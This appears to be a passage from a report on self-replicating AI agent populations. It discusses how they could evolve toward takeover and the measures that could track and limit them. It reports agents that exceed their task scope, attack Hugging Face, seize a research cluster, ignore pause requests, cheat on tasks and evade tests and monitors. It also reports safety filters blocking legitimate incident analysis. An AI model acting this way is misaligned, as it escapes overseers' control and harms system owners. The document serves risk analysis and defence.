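The weakest part of this argument is the claim that people could not switch. Most customers could move to a similar service with a responsible owner, and banks and public bodies usually want to know who they are dealing with. Dependence would be harder to escape if ownerless agents were much cheaper, or if customers relied on them unknowingly through several layers of suppliers.

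*We might be dropping the ball* gives a rare numerical estimate for this kind of outcome, a 60% chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control if AI can copy itself, adapt fully, hide and resist shutdown. The estimate is high largely because of that condition, since an AI that could do all of this would already be very hard to control. According to the essay, the first self-copying agents are unlikely to kill everyone, and the generation after them is a greater concern.

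### When nobody can remove the agents

The same essay argues that if people cannot remove a population of agents, it will eventually evolve towards taking over. Agents that hide well, protect themselves and gather resources would leave more copies. Selection would also act on goals, since agents that care about their own survival will tend to outlast those that do not. If a clean-up missed even one copy, the population could grow back.

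The argument that selection would produce agents that are good at surviving is convincing, but the argument that it would produce agents that take over a country is weaker. Selection favours whatever helps an agent leave copies now, and most steps towards a takeover might not help with that. An agent that attracted attention by seizing a power station could leave fewer copies than one that quietly used a forgotten server. In experiments with Avida, a system for studying evolution in computer programs, the most complex ability never evolved when the simpler steps towards it were not rewarded.

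People's responses would also affect how the agents evolve. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, governments target the most destructive agents first, which keeps those agents to a small share of the population. This favours agents that do little harm, but also agents whose harm is hard to trace.

Persistence is also dangerous because it gives rare events more time to happen. If a population had a 1% chance each year of producing a catastrophic variant, the chance of at least one over 50 years would be about 39%. Better defences could lower the yearly risk, and more capable agents could raise it.

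### Objections and replies

#### Defenders will have better AI

AI companies have stronger models and far more computing power than escaped agents are likely to get. To keep up, the agents would have to improve as fast as the companies' models while hiding from the police and other AI systems. Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected and stopped the attack on its systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the attacking agents broke in.

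However, defenders do not always use the tools they have. OpenAI was not running that monitoring on the tests. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board, and in late June, staff who investigated an alert advised that the test did not need to stop. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact had noticed Claude's break-ins. The Record reports that when Hugging Face tried to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 events from the attack, the models' safety filters blocked some of the work, so the team used an open-weight model instead.

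The objection is strongest against a takeover, which would require the agents to beat the best defenders, and weaker against a worm, which only has to get past the worst ones.

#### Hardware is scarce and open models are weak

Few computers can run a capable model, and even millions of hijacked home devices would add little computing power. A population that took over more powerful machines would be easier to notice, because owners would see slower service and higher bills. To avoid notice, it could work slowly or only at night, but then it would grow more slowly.

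Scarce hardware makes competition for energy very unlikely in the near future. It offers less protection against agents spreading malware or helping attackers, because a few hundred capable agents might be enough for either. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, although they ran on a model that outsiders cannot download.

This last advantage may be temporary. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. By then the companies will have stronger models for defence, but much of the world's older equipment will probably still have the same flaws.

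#### The agents would fight each other

Agents from different lineages would compete for the same machines, money and victims. Even among OpenAI's agents, which shared an aim, one group's activity on Hugging Face's machines blocked another's, and the first group ignored requests to pause. A few agents refused to join the attack, and some took destructive action to stop others from moving private data.

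Of the 533 agents on the message board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, often after recognising that it was outside their task. They had similar models and the same problem to solve, which makes cooperation easier than it would be among rival lineages. Rivalry is therefore a good reason to doubt that a diverse population would act as one, but not to expect less damage, since agents fighting over a hospital's computers could disable them as surely as agents attacking the hospital.

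#### Models inside laboratories are a larger threat

Some critics accept that escaped agents could cause trouble but think that misaligned models inside AI companies could do far more harm. Those models are the most capable ones and help to build their successors. They also already have access to vast computing power, whereas escaped agents would have to find ways to keep running elsewhere on the internet.

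For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk of rogue deployments, in which agents run inside a company without its permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that a model might seek extra computing power because training rewards models for solving problems aggressively, or at least for convincing people that they have solved them. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

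The OpenAI incident supports this view. Agents gained administrator control of one of the company's own research clusters without copying themselves to the outside world. But the two threats are connected, because a model that took control of a company's computers might also be able to copy out its weights. That could give an outside population what it would otherwise lack, a frontier model that its developer could no longer switch off.

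## How agent populations can be tracked and limited

Agents evolve if they copy themselves, pass on changes and multiply at different rates, so people can limit a population by acting on any of these. In the abstract of their paper, which The Living Library reproduces, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make one proposal for each: control replication, treat model variants as genetic material, and change selection pressures so that selection no longer favours deception and loss of control. A fourth group of measures makes agents visible, because people can't limit a population they don't know exists. Most of these measures would work on agents that a company runs, but few would reach open-weight agents on stolen computers.

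### Who can act

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, sorts agent systems by who governs them. In the simplest case, one organisation controls every agent and can stop them all. In the next, several organisations connect their agents under agreed rules, and each can stop only its own. In open environments, agents deal with strangers online and no authority covers them all. An organisation can still restrict its own agents there, but shared identity checks, monitoring and emergency stops need cooperation that nobody has yet organised.

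Reid and colleagues treat runaway self-replication as a risk of open environments. An organisation may believe it has shut its agents down while copies keep running elsewhere, with nobody overseeing them. The organisation might still be held responsible for what they do. Responsibility is less clear for the agents that *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes. They earn enough to pay for their own computers and have no fixed human sponsor, so a regulator would have no operator to fine or order to stop.

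| Measure | Who must act | Main cost | Effect on open-weight agents that nobody runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on new copies | Companies that run agents | Slower work on large jobs | None once someone removes the limits |
| Checks on cloud customers | Cloud companies | Paperwork, less privacy, lost sales | Hinders agents that rent computers but not those that steal them |
| Protection of weights | Developers | Slower research | None on public weights, but keeps stronger models out of reach |
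| Patching and network separation | Owners of computers and devices | Staff time and interruptions | Works whoever runs the agents |
| Lineage records and signed versions | Developers, operators, sites that share models | Review of every change | Works only on machines that refuse unsigned software |
| Rewards for safe behaviour | Customers, marketplaces, insurers | Higher prices | Little, unless the agents need paying customers |
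| Agent identifiers | Standards bodies, online services | Less anonymity | Indirect, since services can refuse agents without one |
| Incident reports | Developers, operators, victims | Staff time and embarrassment | Works if victims notice the agents |
| Watching for unexplained computing use | Cloud companies, owners of computers | Less privacy, false alarms | Works best on powerful machines |

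### When limits should apply

Rana and Singh want developers to assess whether an agent system could evolve, in addition to testing what its model can do. The assessment covers the five properties on their checklist: copying, persistence, variation, selection and access to the outside world. Rana and Singh would then allow a release only if the system meets these conditions:

- It cannot obtain cloud computers on its own.
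- It cannot deploy itself without supervision.
- Every variant carries a signature that its developer can revoke.
- It runs in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can reach.
- An independent system logs its high-risk actions.
- It has passed shutdown tests, set in advance, in situations unlike those it trained on.

The conditions are more useful than the five properties for deciding what to release, because many ordinary products have most of the properties. An OpenClaw agent, for example, keeps lasting files, edits them and uses the internet. Rana and Singh also don't give numerical limits, such as how long a note must last before it counts as heritable, so two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same system. But a ban on renting cloud computers without approval is fairly easy to check.

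### Copying

#### Limits on new instances

Müller and his co-authors want a person to approve any step an AI system takes to deploy or host itself, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. Reid and colleagues suggest capping the number of agents, the resources they use and their total spending.

A limit on copying has to apply to an agent and all its descendants together. If each agent may start two copies, the first agent can have more than a million descendants in the twentieth generation without any of them breaking the rule. A company could prevent this by giving the first agent a fixed budget that all its descendants share.

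Requiring a person to approve each copy would make some useful work impractical, since a coding agent may split a large job among hundreds of short-lived copies. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) also warns that agents could manipulate the people who check their requests, or send them more requests than they can check. A person could instead approve the budget for a whole job.

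Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind also propose an automatic limit. If an agent starts creating new agents unusually fast, the system isolates it and restricts its resources. This is one part of a plan with four layers: rules for the markets in which agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and law. They expect every layer to fail sometimes, so the plan depends on the layers failing for different reasons. If all four relied on the same AI model to detect problems, for example, a problem that the model missed could get past every layer.

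#### Access to computers and weights

Cloud companies could rent powerful processors only to customers whose identity they have checked, and require a person or firm to take responsibility for each account. METR expected agents to get around such checks with shell companies or used gaming GPUs, but evasion costs money. An agent that earns $1.10 an hour on a GPU that costs $1 an hour would have no profit left to fund growth if evasion added ten cents an hour to its costs. Imperfect checks could therefore stop agents that barely cover their costs, though not agents that earn far more than they spend.

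Developers can keep their strongest models out of such populations by protecting the weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes encryption, constant monitoring, detailed logs and a rule that several people must approve access. Developers cannot use these measures to recall weights they have already published.

#### Patching and separation

Fixing security flaws can limit any agent that spreads by breaking into machines, whether or not the agent has an owner. In Palisade's tests, one open-weight model copied itself to 19% of its first targets, so a copy that attacked six such machines would produce an average of 1.14 new copies. If machine owners fixed the flaws in half of the machines, the average would fall to 0.57 and the lineage would die out. But a copy with time to attack twelve machines would again produce an average of 1.14, so machine owners also have to find and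 remove agents quickly.

Network separation limits what an agent can reach. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade with each other in an environment cut off from the open internet, banks and essential services, except through monitored gateways. They suggest that agents for higher-risk sectors might first have to pass tests in a completely sealed environment. Every gateway makes the agents more useful but also gives them a possible way out, which Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem.

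Containing AI agents can slow a company's work even when it controls all of them. After one of its unreleased models reached external systems during tests, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports.

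### Inheritance

Preventing copies from inheriting unapproved changes would stop agents from evolving, though they could still multiply. Müller and his co-authors would require developers to record the origin of two common kinds of model variant, adapters (small files of extra weights that change a model's behaviour) and merges (models that combine the weights of several others), and to submit them for review. Rana and Singh would extend the records to prompts, memories, tools, the models that score an agent during training, and the settings under which it runs.

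Digital signatures could turn these records into a control. A signature is a code computed from a file with a secret key, and the check on it fails if anyone changes a single character of the file. The system would work in three steps:

1. A reviewer approves a version of the agent and signs its files, along with a record of the version it came from.
2. Before a machine starts a copy, it checks the signature and refuses any version that fails.
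3. If a version turns out to be dangerous, the reviewer revokes its signature. The lineage record shows which later versions descend from it, so the reviewer can revoke those too.

If an agent adds an instruction to its notes to start two successors instead of one, the changed file no longer matches its signature. No machine will start a copy with the new instruction until a reviewer approves the change.

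However, working agents change their notes constantly, and nobody could review every edit. A developer could sign only the code and instructions and give each new copy blank notes, but this would lose useful notes, such as those that helped later copies install models in Zhou and Freeman's tests.

Another option is to let agents change themselves only within fixed limits. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) tested this with six AI modules that voted on six proposals. The modules changed their voting rules once, after a check confirmed that the change followed a set of permanent rules. The group then accepted three proposals instead of two, and the permanent rules held. One approved change is far too few to show whether such limits would hold over hundreds of generations.

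Owners also have to cooperate. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes a design in which each new agent gets its own keys, its own permissions, a saved state it can return to, and a goal signed by its owner. But the owner decides when to install updates, and the developers of a lineage have no control over its descendants. If the developers found a dangerous fault, they could warn the owners but not force them to replace their agents.

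Agents can also get tools from outside their lineage. Reid and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute finding that, among servers offering tools to agents, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Signatures would let an agent check who published a tool and whether anyone had altered it, but not whether it was safe, because a careless or malicious publisher can sign a harmful tool.

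Anyone who controls a machine can switch off its signature checks, so signatures would not stop an escaped open-weight agent from changing and copying itself on a computer it had taken over. Lineage records would still help investigators identify the version it came from and the weaknesses it probably shares with related agents.

### Selection

People can also change which agents succeed. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safer agents may lose customers because their checks take time and computing power. If customers cannot tell which agents are safe, they will tend to buy the cheapest.

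Tomašev and colleagues propose several ways to reverse this. Independent safety certificates could let careful agents charge more. Agents might have to put down a deposit before a risky job, and lose it if an overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. Insurers could charge more for agents with weak controls. Marketplaces could charge agents for harm to others, for example with a high fee for filling a shared database with text that is 95% redundant. Tomašev and colleagues admit that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance, so some of these charges would be wrong.

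Müller and his co-authors want routine tests to discourage deception. Such tests can backfire if agents can recognise them, as happened in Avida, where programs evolved to stop copying themselves only while being tested. Fixed limits have a similar weakness, because an agent that learns how many transactions per minute set off an alarm can stay just below that number. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend changing the limits and keeping them secret.

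Certificates, deposits and fees affect only agents that need customers or a marketplace. An agent running on a stolen computer needs neither, and its success depends mostly on how well it spreads and avoids removal.

#### Why removal can leave the hardest agents

An antibiotic kills sensitive bacteria and leaves more room and food for any resistant ones. *Recognition–decision–execution*, a paper on the design of new antibacterial treatments, lists several forms of resistance. Some bacteria pump the drug out, some alter the part of the cell it attacks, some repair their membranes better, and some slow their metabolism. Even doses too weak to stop bacteria from growing can favour resistant variants.

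Efforts to remove agents can have the same effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary agents leave an average of 1.5 successors each, while evasive agents leave 1.4 because hiding takes time. Ordinary agents then slowly become a larger share of the population. The table shows what a weak and a strong clean-up might do.

| | Successors per ordinary agent | Successors per evasive agent | Result |
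|---|---|---|---|
| No clean-up | 1.5 | 1.4 | Both grow, and evasive agents become rarer |
| Weak clean-up | 1.1 | 1.3 | Both grow, and evasive agents take over |
| Strong clean-up | 0.3 | 0.9 | Both die out |

A weak clean-up slows the population's growth at first, so it may look successful. To remove the population for good, defenders have to bring even the most evasive variant below an average of one successor per agent.

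Doctors often combine drugs against infections that readily become resistant, such as tuberculosis, and the same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose one agent in 1,000 can evade a malware scanner, one in 1,000 can survive the cancellation of all stolen passwords, and the two abilities are unrelated. If defenders use both measures at once against 100,000 agents, an average of 0.1 will survive, so usually none will. If they use only the scanner, about 100 will survive. If those 100 multiply to 100,000 before the defenders cancel the passwords, about 100 will probably survive that too, and they will be able to evade both measures.

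Agents could weaken this strategy by sharing what they know. Open Forum notes that a language model might work out what it needs to survive and then find code that provides it. Agents that evade the scanner could then learn from others how to survive the loss of passwords, so the two abilities would no longer be independent. Defenders would have an advantage if they cut the agents' communications first, or acted before the agents could exchange methods.

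### Visibility

#### Agent identifiers

Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent a unique identifier that nobody can forge and linking it to the verified legal identity of its owner. This link would also cover agents that other agents create. If a tenth-generation copy damaged a company's systems, the company could find out who was responsible.

Reid and colleagues explain that agents are hard to identify on the open internet because, although the technical standards exist, no widely trusted organisation issues identifiers to them. The closest precedent for such an organisation is Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues security certificates to websites and became nearly universal. A commercial platform can identify its own agents but has no reason to identify one that someone runs at home, so the system would cover only those who chose to join.

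Withdrawing an identifier is also difficult, because without a central authority there is no reliable way to notify everyone who might check it. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which suits short tasks better than agents that run for months. One owner might also register many agents under different names so that they can vouch for each other. Linking each identifier to a verified person or company would reveal this, but owners would lose their anonymity.

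Escaped agents would not apply for identifiers. Banks, cloud companies and websites could refuse to serve any agent without one, but the agent might pretend to be a person. Reid and colleagues note that capable agents increasingly get past the puzzles that websites use to tell people from machines.

#### Incident reports

A report from one organisation can help others find the same problem. Anthropic, for example, found break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations whose agents interact agree in advance on how to share such reports.

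Companies may hesitate to publish their failures, and victims may not notice an attack, as in at least two of Anthropic's three incidents.

#### Unexplained computing use

Copying and running a model leaves traces. The weights alone can exceed 100 gigabytes, so a large transfer to an unfamiliar machine, followed by heavy use of its GPU, would be a reason to investigate. Ordinary AI work looks similar, however, so a cloud company would need to know a customer's usual activity to tell the two apart. People rarely monitor their home devices.

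Machines with GPUs are worth watching most closely, because copies on weaker computers may depend on them, as they did in Guan and colleagues' worm experiment.

#### Watching the whole population

Tomašev and colleagues also propose mapping which agents deal with each other, to find clusters that are gaining abilities or resources quickly. A marketplace could do this with its own records. But Reid and colleagues point out that no platform sits between the agents in open environments, and methods for combining partial views from many organisations are at an early stage.

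Stopping a population would require similar cooperation. Stock exchanges can halt trading during a crash, but no equivalent exists for agents spread across many platforms, and it is unclear whether a company that triggered a general halt would be legally protected. A central authority could solve some of these problems, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people or the agents themselves might take control of it and disable the safeguards or use them as weapons.

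### What developers and the law require

#### Developers' frameworks

OpenAI still treats self-replication as a concern, but not as one of its main categories of risk. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from 2025, lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as a research category, which covers abilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for closer tracking. OpenAI said it was still developing tests for these abilities. The three categories that the *Preparedness Framework* does track are biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

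The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, has a category for loss of control, but neither the category's definition nor its three risk tiers mention self-replication. The top tier comes close by including a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". If a model's remaining risk is too high, OpenAI must add further safeguards before deploying it. However, OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and it decides for itself whether a model has reached one.

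Outsiders may disagree with the company's judgement. After the attack on Hugging Face, some safety experts argued that the models responsible might already have crossed OpenAI's red lines, as Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…*.

Other frameworks are more explicit. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a document on METR's website, lists self-replication as a possible source of loss of control. Anthropic has a more specific objective, which is to keep unauthorised replication below the level at which it sustains itself. Even below that level, a steady supply of new stray agents could produce a large population.

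#### European rules

Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks that deserve attention. Recitals explain a law but do not impose duties. Article 55 is binding, and requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity.

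The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, also lists self-replication as a possible source of loss of control, one of four risks that developers must assess. Neither text bans agents that copy themselves or requires lineage records. Rana and Singh object that existing rules focus on a model's intended use, its capabilities and human oversight. A system could satisfy such rules and still become a population of agents that persist, change and undergo selection.

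The rules may also fail to cover the models most likely to spread. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the one that copied itself across four machines in Palisade's demonstration, would exceed the threshold only after training on about 62 trillion tokens.

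### Acting early

Müller and colleagues compare the present to the period before COVID-19. They argue that scientists already knew how new diseases could pass from animals to people, and that stricter regulation could have made this less likely. They do not want to wait for an equivalent disaster with AI.

Early preparation helps because agents can copy themselves quickly. If a population doubled every four days, a delay of four weeks would make it 128 times as large. It would also contain more variants, some of which might survive the first attempt to remove them. Companies and governments could save much of that time by deciding in advance who may order a shutdown, whom to contact at each cloud company, and who pays for mistakes.

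Some precautions would be worthwhile even if agents never evolved. Patching software, separating test systems from the internet and sharing incident reports also protect against human criminals and ordinary accidents. A shared budget for an agent and all its descendants would help companies control their spending.

The case is weaker for restricting everyone who uses open models. Müller and his co-authors support licences and staged releases, as well as reviews of adapters and merges, many of which are made by hobbyists and researchers. Large companies could afford the reviews more easily than volunteers could, and people in countries without such rules could carry on as before. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face's team, for example, used one to analyse the attack on its systems.

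Restrictions also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, including those of models that have copied themselves in tests. Restrictions could still keep more capable models out of future populations, which matters more if open models soon match the one behind the Hugging Face attack. A developer could test whether a new model can replicate while only a few trusted users have access, and then decide whether to publish its weights. This would delay useful research by weeks or months, but the developer could not withdraw the weights after publishing them.
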